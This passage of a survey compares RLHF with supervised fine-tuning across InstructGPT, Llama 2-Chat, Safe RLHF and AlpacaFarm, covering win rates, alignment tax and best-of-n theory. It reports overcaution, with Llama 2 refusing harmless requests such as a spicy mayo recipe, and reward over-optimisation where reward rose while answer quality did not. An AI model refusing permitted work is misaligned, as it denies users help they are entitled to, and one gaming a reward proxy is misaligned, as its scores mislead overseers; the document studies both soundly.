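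The 73.4% win rate over SFT may be too high. The log-odds conversion from the first section predicts that a model with these scores would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time and the T0 model 88% of the time, but the labellers' direct comparisons gave 78% and 79%. Working backwards from those comparisons, InstructGPT would beat the SFT model only 58% to 60% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also describe the FLAN and T0 models as "slightly worse" than SFT, which seems inconsistent with losing 70% of comparisons. The version published at NeurIPS later that year kept this description and the 85% and 71% figures, but dropped the 73.4% and the two figures that went with it. The conversion is only approximate, so none of this proves an error. A cautious estimate is that InstructGPT beats SFT at 175B in 60% to 73% of direct comparisons.

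The ordering is on firmer ground. Measured against the 175B SFT model, plain GPT-3 did worst, followed by prompted GPT-3, SFT and PPO.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates how much more pretraining compute a model without SFT and PPO would need to match one trained with both. The estimate is 130 times as much on some language benchmarks and 3,900 times as much in preference ratings. The paper gives reasons to doubt both numbers, and neither separates the reward model's contribution from that of SFT.

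A later repetition with open software found a gain at the lower end of the range. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which presents a framework for this kind of training, reports results from taking Meta's 7B Llama 2 model through all three stages, with 50,000 demonstrations and about 200,000 preference comparisons. The PPO model beat the SFT model 63.5% of the time on 160 prompts, with a standard error of 3.8 points. DPO won 60.1% of the time. The paper says PPO outperforms DPO, but the gap between them is smaller than one standard error and can't support that claim.

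### A million public examples against 13,000 demonstrations

As a second kind of supervised baseline, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 separately on the FLAN and T0 collections, using about a million examples from each and keeping the version of each model with the highest reward-model score. Both models beat plain GPT-3, roughly matched prompted GPT-3 and did worse than the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations.

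More training wouldn't have closed the gap, because the FLAN model's reward score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues blame the mix of tasks. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also suspect that public datasets lack the variety of real users' inputs.

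The gain from a reward model therefore depends heavily on which supervised model it is compared with. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN and T0 models close to 80% of the time, but much of that advantage comes from better demonstrations rather than from preference data.

### Other labellers, same vendors

A reward model might learn only the tastes of the 40 people who labelled its data. To check, the team hired a separate group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These labellers ranked the models in much the same order as the original labellers did, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for plain GPT-3, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on them.

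The team also split the training labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%, a small drop. The training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, which left little room for the first figure to be higher.

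All of the labellers came from Upwork or Scale AI, and the researchers wrote the instructions for all of them. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. The labellers were judging answers to other people's prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. The tests are good evidence that the gain doesn't depend on the preferences of a few individuals, but they can't show that the customers would have agreed.

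### What PPO cost on public benchmarks

Training on customers' prompts made the models worse at some standard tests, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The table gives scores with a few worked examples in the prompt, and higher scores are better. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension and are scored by overlap with the correct answer. The translation test is from French to English.

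| Test | Size | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1.3B | 58.9 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| SQuAD | 6B | 62.3 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| SQuAD | 175B | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 1.3B | 25.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| DROP | 6B | 30.1 | 31.0 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| DROP | 175B | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation | 1.3B | 31.4 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
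| Translation | 6B | 35.5 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
| Translation | 175B | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

SFT alone caused some of the drop in scores, especially in the smaller models. PPO lowered scores further mainly at 175B, where it scored 8 to 14 points below SFT on all three tests. At 1.3B the two were within about 3 points. The reason for this difference is unclear, but the team could try only two learning rates at 175B, so poor tuning is one possibility.

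To counter the drop in scores, the team also trained the model to predict text from GPT-3's original corpus alongside each PPO update, using eight passages for every episode. This roughly doubled the training time. It brought the 175B model back to GPT-3's level on SQuAD and most of the way back on the other two tests, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model recovered less fully on SQuAD, scoring 59.9 against GPT-3's 64.3. The name InstructGPT normally refers to this version.

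Raising the KL penalty, the more obvious fix, didn't fully restore the scores on the 1.3B model even at 100 times the default weight, and that weight cut the reward sharply. Human ratings were best at a weight of around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor with no penalty or a weight of 2.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, human raters found that the PPO models made only a small, though significant, improvement over GPT-3. Automatic scoring rated 27% of the 175B SFT model's answers both true and informative, compared with 75% for PPO and 69% for PPO with the pretraining mix. But Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, two of the benchmark's creators, pointed out that these scores overstated the PPO models' gains.

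### How fair the SFT baseline was

The SFT baseline had some help from preference data. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, which is usually the signal to stop. The team trained for 16 passes anyway, because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving, and chose the final version by its reward-model score. A team with no preference data would probably have stopped early and ended up with a worse model, so in this respect the experiment understates what preference data adds.

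Other choices favoured PPO. The team picked the final PPO models by human ratings, which are a more direct guide to the final evaluation than the reward model's scores. PPO also started from a different SFT model than the baseline, one trained for two passes through the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in, so the comparison isn't a strict before and after. This probably matters little, since PPO's results weren't sensitive to the starting model.

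The difference in human effort is harder to dismiss. The PPO model benefited from all the demonstrations plus rankings for another 33,207 prompts, while the SFT model had only the demonstrations. As in the Reddit experiment, there was no control in which the labellers spent the ranking hours writing more or better answers, so the result can't show that ranking was the better use of their time.

### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

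In January 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API and described the method as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A footnote to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) added that the API models were trained on the same feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". For most of that year, many people mistakenly thought they were using the models from this experiment.

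Late in the year OpenAI published an index of its models and their training methods, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces in part. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, its name for supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Only the newer text-davinci-003, which researchers later used as a reference model in win-rate comparisons, was trained with PPO against a reward model. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), the older text-davinci-001 was also trained with FeedME.

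The news contradicted *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post that had blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's tendency to return nearly the same text repeatedly. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports discussions with dozens of people over several months about the model's behaviour "due to RLHF", to which none of them objected. That November, Long Ouyang had told Scale AI (2022), a company that supplies labelled data, that his team still used supervised learning but that it was "just not the main one".

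The disclosure gave people a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning was worth the effort. OpenAI's most capable instruction-following model for much of 2022, text-davinci-002, had only supervised training, and customers had willingly paid for it. OpenAI's documentation from mid-2023, copied in the blog post *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), describes text-davinci-002 as having "similar capabilities" to text-davinci-003.

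This doubt is stronger than the evidence supports. People can strongly prefer one of two models with similar capabilities, because fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities that the model acquired in pretraining, as OpenAI had argued in its January announcement. Comparing these two models is also a poor test of the training method, because the method may not be the only difference between them. OpenAI warned in its index that models trained by the same method might have used different data.

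FeedME also uses more human judgement than the word "supervised" implies. In the toy case from the first section, the SFT model gives the good answer one time in ten. If labellers rate its answers accurately and the developers keep only the top-rated ones, a model trained on those will give the good answer every time, as the reward-trained policy does when the KL penalty is close to zero. The labellers take the place of the reward model, and must rate about ten answers for every one kept. Jan Leike, a leader of the InstructGPT project, also said that the rated answers came from a mix of earlier trained models. If some of those had been through PPO, text-davinci-002 was partly trained to imitate the results of reinforcement learning.

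One outside experiment, *SuperHF* (2023), has tested reinforcement learning on top of this kind of supervised training. It compares ways of fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B, including a FeedME-style version. RLHF raised that version's average reward-model score only marginally, and it did not raise the score at all when it started from the plain pretrained model. This fits the idea that filtered demonstrations capture much of what a reward model offers, but the evidence is thin. No humans judged the answers, and the paper promotes a rival to RLHF, so its RLHF runs may have been poorly tuned.

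## Llama 2 and smaller assistants: helpfulness and safety measured separately

InstructGPT had a single reward model, so its scores combined everything that could make labellers prefer one answer to another. In 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat assistants with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, trained with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The two goals can conflict, since an assistant that refuses every request is safe but useless. Experiments that measure them separately often, but not always, find a larger gain over SFT on safety than on helpfulness.

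### 27,540 demonstrations and 1.4 million comparisons

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data. Results improved notably when it replaced millions of third-party examples with a few thousand better ones from its own vendors. This agrees with InstructGPT's results on FLAN and T0. Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations but collected 1,418,091 preference comparisons in 14 weekly batches, about 51 for every demonstration.

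For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one and rated how much better it was. Fresh batches of comparisons kept the reward models accurate on answers from the latest policy. Later batches were harder to judge because, as the models improved, a growing share of the pairs were almost equal in quality.

Annotators followed different instructions for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer and then chose the safer of two answers. In 18% of these pairs only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. During PPO, the safety reward model set the reward for prompts that the team had tagged as risky and for any answer whose safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness reward model set the reward.

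Meta used only best-of-n fine-tuning, which it calls rejection sampling, up to the fourth RLHF version, and later versions added PPO. In best-of-n fine-tuning, a reward model selects the best of several answers the model generates, and the model then trains on the selected answers with the ordinary SFT loss. This is close to OpenAI's FeedME, which used human labellers instead of a reward model. Only the 70B model generated answers, and the smaller models trained on its selected answers, so part of their improvement comes from copying a larger model.

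The third version, trained only on the second version's answers, got worse at rhyming verse. Meta fixed this by training on the best answers from all earlier versions.

### Progress against ChatGPT, by three judges

Meta compared each version of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. With Meta's own reward models as judges, Llama 2-Chat's win rate was above 50% on both sets from about the third RLHF version. With GPT-4 as judge, its advantage was smaller, but the latest version's win rate was still above 60%.

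Meta's reward models are likely to overstate the progress, for several reasons. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat to score highly on these models and their predecessors, which also amplified any errors in its favour. Meta then used the scores to choose between candidate versions. And the reward models were trained on judgements by annotators who followed Meta's guidelines and mostly compared Llama 2-Chat's answers, which puts ChatGPT's answers at a disadvantage.

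To check for this problem, Touvron and colleagues confirmed that average reward scores rose with human ratings on a seven-point scale. They also tracked a second reward model trained on public data, which showed no divergence. The first check does not rule out a bonus for Llama 2-Chat's style, because scores could include that bonus at every level of quality and still rise with quality.

Human raters found Llama 2-Chat 70B and ChatGPT closer still. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5%, and lost 32.5%. ChatGPT had been given Llama 2-Chat's system prompt, and removing it raised Llama 2-Chat's win rate to 44%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks. Because the raters compared finished models with competitors, the results can't isolate the gain over SFT.

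### Judging answers and writing them

Many members of the Llama 2 team initially preferred supervised annotation but came to prefer reinforcement learning, partly because it took less time and money. They also explain why they think it works so well.

Even skilled annotators vary in how well they write, so a model trained with SFT learns to copy some poor answers, and the best annotators' writing limits its performance. Touvron and colleagues think people vary less when they compare two answers, so a reward model quickly learns to give the worst ones low scores. The policy can also produce answers that no annotator would have written, and people can still judge them.

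The main exhibit in the Llama 2 paper is a chart of the reward scores given to answers from successive versions of the model, from SFT to RLHF. The lowest-scoring answers gradually disappear and the distribution shifts towards higher scores. The chart has no data on how consistently annotators write or judge answers. Training selected answers for high reward, so the scores would have risen even if the annotators had judged badly.

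In a check of 180 examples, Meta found that the SFT model's answers were often competitive with the handwritten ones. This suggests that more demonstrations from the same people would have added little. It doesn't show that the model had become better than its annotators, since a model that imitated them perfectly would match them too. Meta moved its annotation effort to comparisons as a result. It made the same change for safety after only a few thousand demonstrations, when the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

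*JudgmentBench* (2026) provides better evidence that comparing is a good way to judge. Annotators evaluated answers whose order of quality the researchers had fixed in advance. Pairwise comparisons recovered that order with a rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for scoring with a detailed rubric, and took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7. The advantage in accuracy was much smaller on a second measure based on win rates, 66.9% against 54.2%. The annotators didn't write any answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparing is easier than writing.

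Meta's figures also show that comparing answers is hard. Touvron and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on helpfulness. The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of held-out pairs, and on 80.7% of those where the annotator had called one answer significantly better. Like the earlier experiments, Meta's had no control that spent the same money on writing answers, a comparison that a later section discusses.

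### Counting the ties

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) compared SFT and RLHF models directly, working mainly with 7B models in English and Chinese. They trained the English reward model on 118,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 42,000 about harmlessness, all from a public Anthropic dataset.

With ordinary PPO, the reward score kept rising, but human and GPT-4 evaluations did not improve, and the answers became longer and more uniform. The researchers stabilised training by normalising and clipping the rewards and adding a KL penalty, among other changes. PPO with a reward model could then improve their SFT model, but running PPO on the pretrained model without SFT badly damaged its command of language.

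The best-known result comes from a head-to-head comparison of the English RLHF and SFT models. Human raters preferred the RLHF model in 62% of comparisons on harmlessness and the SFT model in 5%. On helpfulness, they preferred the RLHF model in 44% and the SFT model in 30%. The remaining comparisons were ties. These percentages are not separate win rates against a common opponent such as ChatGPT. The table shows the results with ties dropped or split equally between the models, alongside Meta's human evaluation.

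| Comparison | Win | Loss | Tie | Win rate, ties dropped | Win rate, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan RLHF against SFT, harmlessness | 62% | 5% | 33% | 93% | 79% |
| Fudan RLHF against SFT, helpfulness | 44% | 30% | 26% | 59% | 57% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B against ChatGPT, helpfulness | 36% | 32.5% | 31.5% | 53% | 52% |

How ties are counted changes the harmlessness result by 14 points but hardly affects the others. Splitting them is fairer for estimating how often users would notice an improvement, and it matches the head-to-head rates in the first section. With either method, the safety gain is much larger than the helpfulness gain. GPT-4 gave similar results as a judge, but it recorded more ties on the harmful prompts and a larger RLHF advantage on helpfulness than the human raters did.

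In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues compared their models with ChatGPT on harmlessness prompts only, with GPT-4 as the judge. RLHF reduced the English model's losses from 45% to 24% of prompts and the Chinese model's from 37% to 29%. ChatGPT was still ahead, and some of the avoided losses may have been ties rather than wins.

### Why safety gains tend to look larger

Part of the explanation is that telling a safe answer from an unsafe one is easier than telling a good answer from a slightly better one. Meta's safety reward model ranked pairs correctly 94.3% of the time when only one answer was safe, but 56.9% of the time when both were. More than half of the model's accuracy above chance came from the 18% of pairs in which only the preferred answer was safe. Improving helpfulness usually means ranking two acceptable answers, where the reward signal is much noisier.

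Meta's raters also agreed more about safety than about helpfulness, with an average AC2 of 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat's answers. However, they were rating single answers for violations, and Llama 2-Chat's answers contained few. Agreement was lower for models with more violations, so the 0.92 is high partly because raters easily agree that a harmless answer is harmless.

Refusal is also a single behaviour that works for almost any harmful request, whereas a more helpful answer is different for every prompt. An SFT model that already refuses some requests only needs to be made more likely to refuse. When asked to write a scam email requesting $10,000, an early SFT version of Llama 2-Chat wrote one, while the final version declined and suggested ethical ways to communicate.

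The size of the gain also depends on how much SFT leaves to improve, and this can reverse the pattern. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) started from Alpaca-7B, a model fine-tuned on 52,000 public instruction examples. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximised reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. A multiplier on the cost rose when the policy exceeded the limit and fell when it was within it.

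After three rounds, human raters put the model 364 Elo points above Alpaca on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80% against Alpaca. When GPT-4 did the rating, the gain was larger on harmlessness (268 points) than on helpfulness (245). The share of harmful answers fell from 53% to 2.5%, which is a large safety gain, but Alpaca had at least as much room to improve on helpfulness. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a large set of high-quality demonstrations, which probably helps explain Alpaca's weakness there.

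Their annotators didn't find safety easier to rank than helpfulness, either. They agreed on 66.5% of safety rankings and 69.0% of helpfulness rankings, compared with 61.7% when a single judgement had to cover both. This fits Meta's figures, in which separating safe answers from unsafe ones was the easy part.

### Safety training for reasoning models

If safety is a clear distinction that a model can learn as one general behaviour, good demonstrations should teach it well too. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tests this on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and can be much less safe than ordinary assistants. On questions about deception, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.35, while an ordinary assistant of the same size and architecture scored 0.91.

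The researchers used the same prompts to train this model and Qwen3-8B either with SFT on STAR-1, a set of demonstrations produced by DeepSeek-R1, or with reinforcement learning using a public reward model, without first doing SFT on those demonstrations. They also tried SFT on SafeChain, a less strictly filtered set. AttaQ consists of adversarial questions, and a separate reward model scores the answers. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses risky requests, as judged by GPT-4o. Higher scores are safer on both.

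| Model and test | Before | SFT on SafeChain | SFT on STAR-1 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 7B, AttaQ | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B, AIR-Bench | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

SFT on STAR-1 produced 61% to 95% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, while SFT on SafeChain did not improve one model and made the other worse. The starting point also mattered. The DeepSeek model gained 0.41 on AttaQ, while Qwen3-8B, which was already safer, gained 0.08. These results suggest that a lopsided result such as Fudan's 62% to 5% is due in large part to SFT data with too few good safety demonstrations.

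Reinforcement learning still scored higher in all four rows, by 0.02 to 0.07. It also depended less on a match between the demonstrations and the model. SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the DeepSeek model. Jia and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that STAR-1 came from DeepSeek-R1. The reward model needs no example answers, and on Granite reinforcement learning beat SFT in most categories of harm.

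The paper's claim that SFT damages reasoning is less well supported. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, SFT on STAR-1 lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 49.2% to 47.5%, while reinforcement learning left it at 49.7%. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy was higher after SFT (59.8%) than after reinforcement learning (58.3%). The large losses came from SFT on the weaker demonstration sets.

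### Refusing harmless requests

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench. Meta measured such refusals and found that Llama 2-Chat, when trained on all of its safety data, wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Both rates rose as Meta added safety data.

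Users noticed that Llama 2 refused harmless requests. Interconnects' newsletter post *Llama 2 follow-up* describes the model declining to explain how to make spicy mayo or how to kill a process, which means stopping a computer program. The audit *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes exaggerated refusal as a possible side effect of stronger safety optimisation. Reward models aren't the only cause, since *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports the same problem with safety training by SFT.

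A separate helpfulness score doesn't reliably detect false refusals. As Meta added safety data to Llama 2's training, the mean helpfulness score stayed constant while false refusals became more common. Ordinary prompts rarely trigger these refusals, so the score did not reflect the increase.

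## AlpacaFarm: seven ways of using preferences compared with supervised fine-tuning

OpenAI and Meta had each tested one or two ways of using preference comparisons, on models that few universities could afford to train. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), most of them at Stanford University, compared seven ways on a 7B model. They did so partly because text-davinci-002 had raised doubts about reinforcement learning.

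AlpacaFarm is a simulator that uses language models in place of human labellers, so that researchers can test methods cheaply before paying people. To check the simulator, the team also trained the main methods on human-labelled comparisons and had people judge the results. These human results are the experiment's best evidence of how much preferences add to SFT.

### One model, 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 pairs

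The data came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by text-davinci-003. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of these demonstrations, and all seven methods started from the resulting SFT model. This model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and a judge picked the better one. Methods such as PPO also used a further 20,000 instructions, without answers, for training.

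The human judges were crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of 34 candidates who took a 25-question test, the team kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time, and later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Labelling the 10,000 pairs cost about $3,000.

The simulated judge was a pool of 13 set-ups built on GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, with different prompts and worked examples. Two of them were told to prefer long or short answers. The simulator reversed a quarter of the pool's choices at random to imitate human inconsistency when labelling training data, but not when judging finished models. Simulated training labels cost $6 per thousand, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones.

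For the test, each model answered 805 instructions from five public collections, and a judge compared each answer with text-davinci-003's. Because text-davinci-003 also wrote the training demonstrations, a model that copied them perfectly would win about 50% of the time.

These are the seven methods:

- Binary FeedME continues supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer in each pair. It adapts OpenAI's FeedME to pairs.
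- Binary reward conditioning trains on both answers, with a marker in front of each for "preferred" or "rejected". At test time the model generates its answer after the "preferred" marker.
- DPO trains on the pairs with the loss given in the first section.
- Best-of-n picks from 1,024 answers by the SFT model.
- Expert iteration fine-tunes the SFT model on best-of-n answers to new instructions, much as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat.
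- PPO optimises against the reward model with a KL penalty, as for InstructGPT.
- Quark sorts the policy's answers into bins by reward-model score and trains on the top bin, also with a KL penalty.

Best-of-n, expert iteration, PPO and Quark need a reward model, which the team trained on the 10,000 comparisons. Binary FeedME, reward conditioning and DPO learn from the comparisons directly.

### The gain against a third model

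The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003, in per cent. For the seven methods, the simulated column shows results when simulated annotators labelled the training data and judged the test, and the human column shows results when people did both.

| Model | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 ± 1.4 | 69.8 ± 1.6 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 ± 1.7 | 52.9 ± 1.7 |
| PPO | 46.8 ± 1.8 | 55.1 ± 1.7 |
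| DPO | 46.8 ± 1.7 | not tested |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 ± 1.7 | 50.7 ± 1.8 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 ± 1.7 | 45.7 ± 1.7 |
| SFT, 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2 ± 1.7 | 40.7 ± 1.7 |
| SFT, 10,000 demonstrations | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 44.3 ± 1.7 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 ± 1.7 | 37.9 ± 1.7 |
| Quark | 35.6 ± 1.7 | not tested |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4 ± 1.6 | not tested |
| text-davinci-001 | 24.4 ± 1.5 | 32.5 ± 1.6 |
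| LLaMA 7B, pretrained only | 11.3 ± 1.1 | 6.5 ± 0.9 |

The error bars match one standard error for 805 comparisons. With human judges, PPO leads the SFT model it started from by 10.8 points, or about four and a half standard errors of the difference. Best-of-1024 leads by 6.4 points, about two and a half standard errors. Expert iteration leads by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

The paper's abstract reports a "+10% improvement in win-rate against Davinci003" for PPO. This is a gain in percentage points over the SFT model's win rate, 10.8 with human judges and 10.1 with simulated judges. The human gain is 24% of the SFT model's own win rate. Both models were compared with Davinci003, so the gain isn't the margin by which PPO beats SFT. Converting the win rates through log odds gives an estimate that the PPO model would win about 61% of direct comparisons with the SFT model (60%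 with simulated judges), which is near the bottom of the range estimated earlier for InstructGPT.

SFT supplied most of the improvement over the pretrained model. In log odds, LLaMA 7B scores −2.67, rising to −0.23 after SFT and +0.20 after PPO, so SFT accounts for about 85% of the total gain. In percentage points, its share is 78%. Moving the base model's 6.5% score up or down by its error bar changes the log-odds share by only about a point.

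More demonstrations did not clearly help. The SFT model trained on all 52,000 scored 3.6 points below the 10,000-demonstration model with human judges and 2.5 points above it with simulated ones, and both differences could be noise. Imitation had little room to raise the score further, because a perfect copy of the teacher would reach 50% and the smaller SFT model was already within six points of that. The PPO model scored five points above 50%. All 52,000 answers came from the same teacher, so the comparison tests only the number of demonstrations, and better ones might have raised the SFT score.

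### What fine-tuning on preferred answers can achieve

Binary FeedME learned from as many human comparisons as PPO did, yet scored 17 points lower. Some of that gap follows from simple probability.

Take one prompt, and let w(y) be the chance that answer y beats a fresh answer from the same SFT model. Two answers from one model are equally likely to win, so w averages ½ over the model's answers. Now draw a pair and keep the winner. Answer y is the one kept if it comes first and wins or comes second and wins, and each of these has probability π₀(y) · w(y). A model that imitates the kept answers perfectly therefore gives y with probability

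π(y) = 2 · π₀(y) · w(y)

Its win rate against the SFT model is the average of w over its own answers:

win rate = Σ π(y) · w(y) = 2 · E[w²] = 2 · (¼ + Var(w)) = ½ + 2 · Var(w)

Here E and Var are the mean and variance over the SFT model's answers. Zhang and Ranganath proved this result and a version averaged over many prompts. If the SFT model's answers are all equally good, the variance is zero and fine-tuning on the preferred ones gains nothing. The variance is largest when the judge ranks all the answers in one consistent order and the model rarely gives the same answer twice. In that case w is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, and the win rate is two thirds.

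The formula for π(y) also means that fine-tuning on preferred answers can at most double an answer's probability, since w is never more than 1. In the toy case from the first section, the good answer has w = 0.84 and the poor one 0.46. Fine-tuning on preferred answers raises the share of good answers from 10% to 17%, and the new model beats the old one 52.6% of the time. Training against the reward with β = 1 raises the share to 45%.

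Random labelling errors cut the gain further. If the labeller reverses a quarter of the choices, each answer's measured chance of winning is half as far from ½ as its true chance. Zhang and Ranganath's second theorem, which covers any rule for selecting training answers, then gives a win rate of ½ + Var(w), so the ceiling drops from 67% to 58%.

AlpacaFarm's results were worse than the theory allows. The predicted gain depends on a variance, which can't be negative, so a model trained on preferences shouldn't win less than 50% of the time against the SFT model. Estimates using log odds put Binary FeedME's win rate at 50% according to simulated judges and 43% according to people. One likely reason is sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. The SFT model wrote the training pairs at temperature 1.0, but in the test all the models except best-of-n used 0.7, which favours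 likelier tokens. The formula compares the new model with the SFT model at 1.0, and the SFT model may well have been better at 0.7.

### The best-of-n ceiling

With a reward model, selection can be much stricter than picking one answer out of two. Suppose the reward model ranks answers exactly as the judge does. Draw n answers from the SFT model, keep the best, and let the SFT model write one more. All n + 1 answers come from the same source, so each is equally likely to be the best of the lot. The kept answer loses only if the extra one is the best, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). Its win rate is therefore

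n / (n + 1)

Two draws give two thirds, the same as perfect imitation of the preferred answer in each pair. Sixteen draws give 94%, and 1,024 give 99.9%.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) proved the n/(n + 1) formula for a model that never repeats an answer in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They also showed that no policy at the same KL divergence from the SFT model can beat best-of-n's win rate by as much as one percentage point. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound when answers can repeat. The KL formula in the first section, which researchers had often treated as exact, is also an upper bound. In the toy case, the true divergence never exceeds 2.30, however many answers the system draws.

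The measured win rates were far below the ceiling. Best-of-1024 would beat the SFT model about 56% of the time according to people and 59% according to simulated judges. Some of the shortfall is disagreement among the judges, since a single crowdworker matched the majority vote of three others only 66% of the time. But crowdworkers can agree when the difference is plain, and they preferred text-davinci-003 to the pretrained LLaMA in 93.5% of comparisons. Either the 1,024 answers differed little in quality or the reward model often failed to pick the best. Best-of-16 scored 51% with human judges, as good as best-of-1024, while drawing a sixty-fourth as many answers.

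Expert iteration fine-tunes a model on best-of-n answers, aiming to match best-of-n without generating extra answers for each prompt. It trailed best-of-n by 3 points with simulated judges and 5 with people. Gui and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning a 2.8B model on best-of-8 answers improved it only marginally. They attribute this to inefficient use of data, since supervised training on the winner discards the other answers, as binary FeedME does with rejected ones. A loss that also used the worst of the eight answers did far better. AlpacaFarm isn't the strongest test of expert iteration, because it reports a single round, while Meta repeated best-of-n fine-tuning over several versions of Llama 2-Chat.

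### Whether a separate reward model is necessary

Dubois and colleagues suggest that learning a reward model may be important, since Binary FeedME and reward conditioning did not improve on SFT. Their DPO result weakens this explanation, because DPO has no separate reward model yet scored 46.8% with simulated judges, the same as PPO. Like PPO, DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, and it trains the policy to move away from the rejected answer as well as towards the preferred one. That may matter more than having a separate reward model.

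The tie rests on one run with simulated labels. Later and larger comparisons favour PPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), PPO beat DPO on every preference dataset tested, with the same base models and data. On preferences from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, PPO improved on the SFT model and DPO did not. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

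*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports scores of 0.532 for SFT, 0.615 for DPO and 0.718 for PPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. When the researchers trained on only one part of the preference data, DPO fell to 0.544, about the same as SFT, while PPO still scored 0.602. Human judges preferred PPO's answer to DPO's in 45% of comparisons and DPO's in 29%, with 26% ties. A plausible reason for DPO's weaker results is that it relies on stored pairs, as discussed in the first section.

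### Noisy labels and over-optimisation

For anyone running these methods, the most useful result is that the win rate rose, peaked and then fell as Dubois and colleagues optimised harder, by adding PPO steps or drawing more answers for best-of-n and expert iteration. This happened both with human labels and judges and with the noisy pool of simulated judges. With human labels and judges, PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of a planned 390 steps. At 512 answers a step, that is between 20,000 and 41,000 answers, compared with a million in the Reddit experiments.

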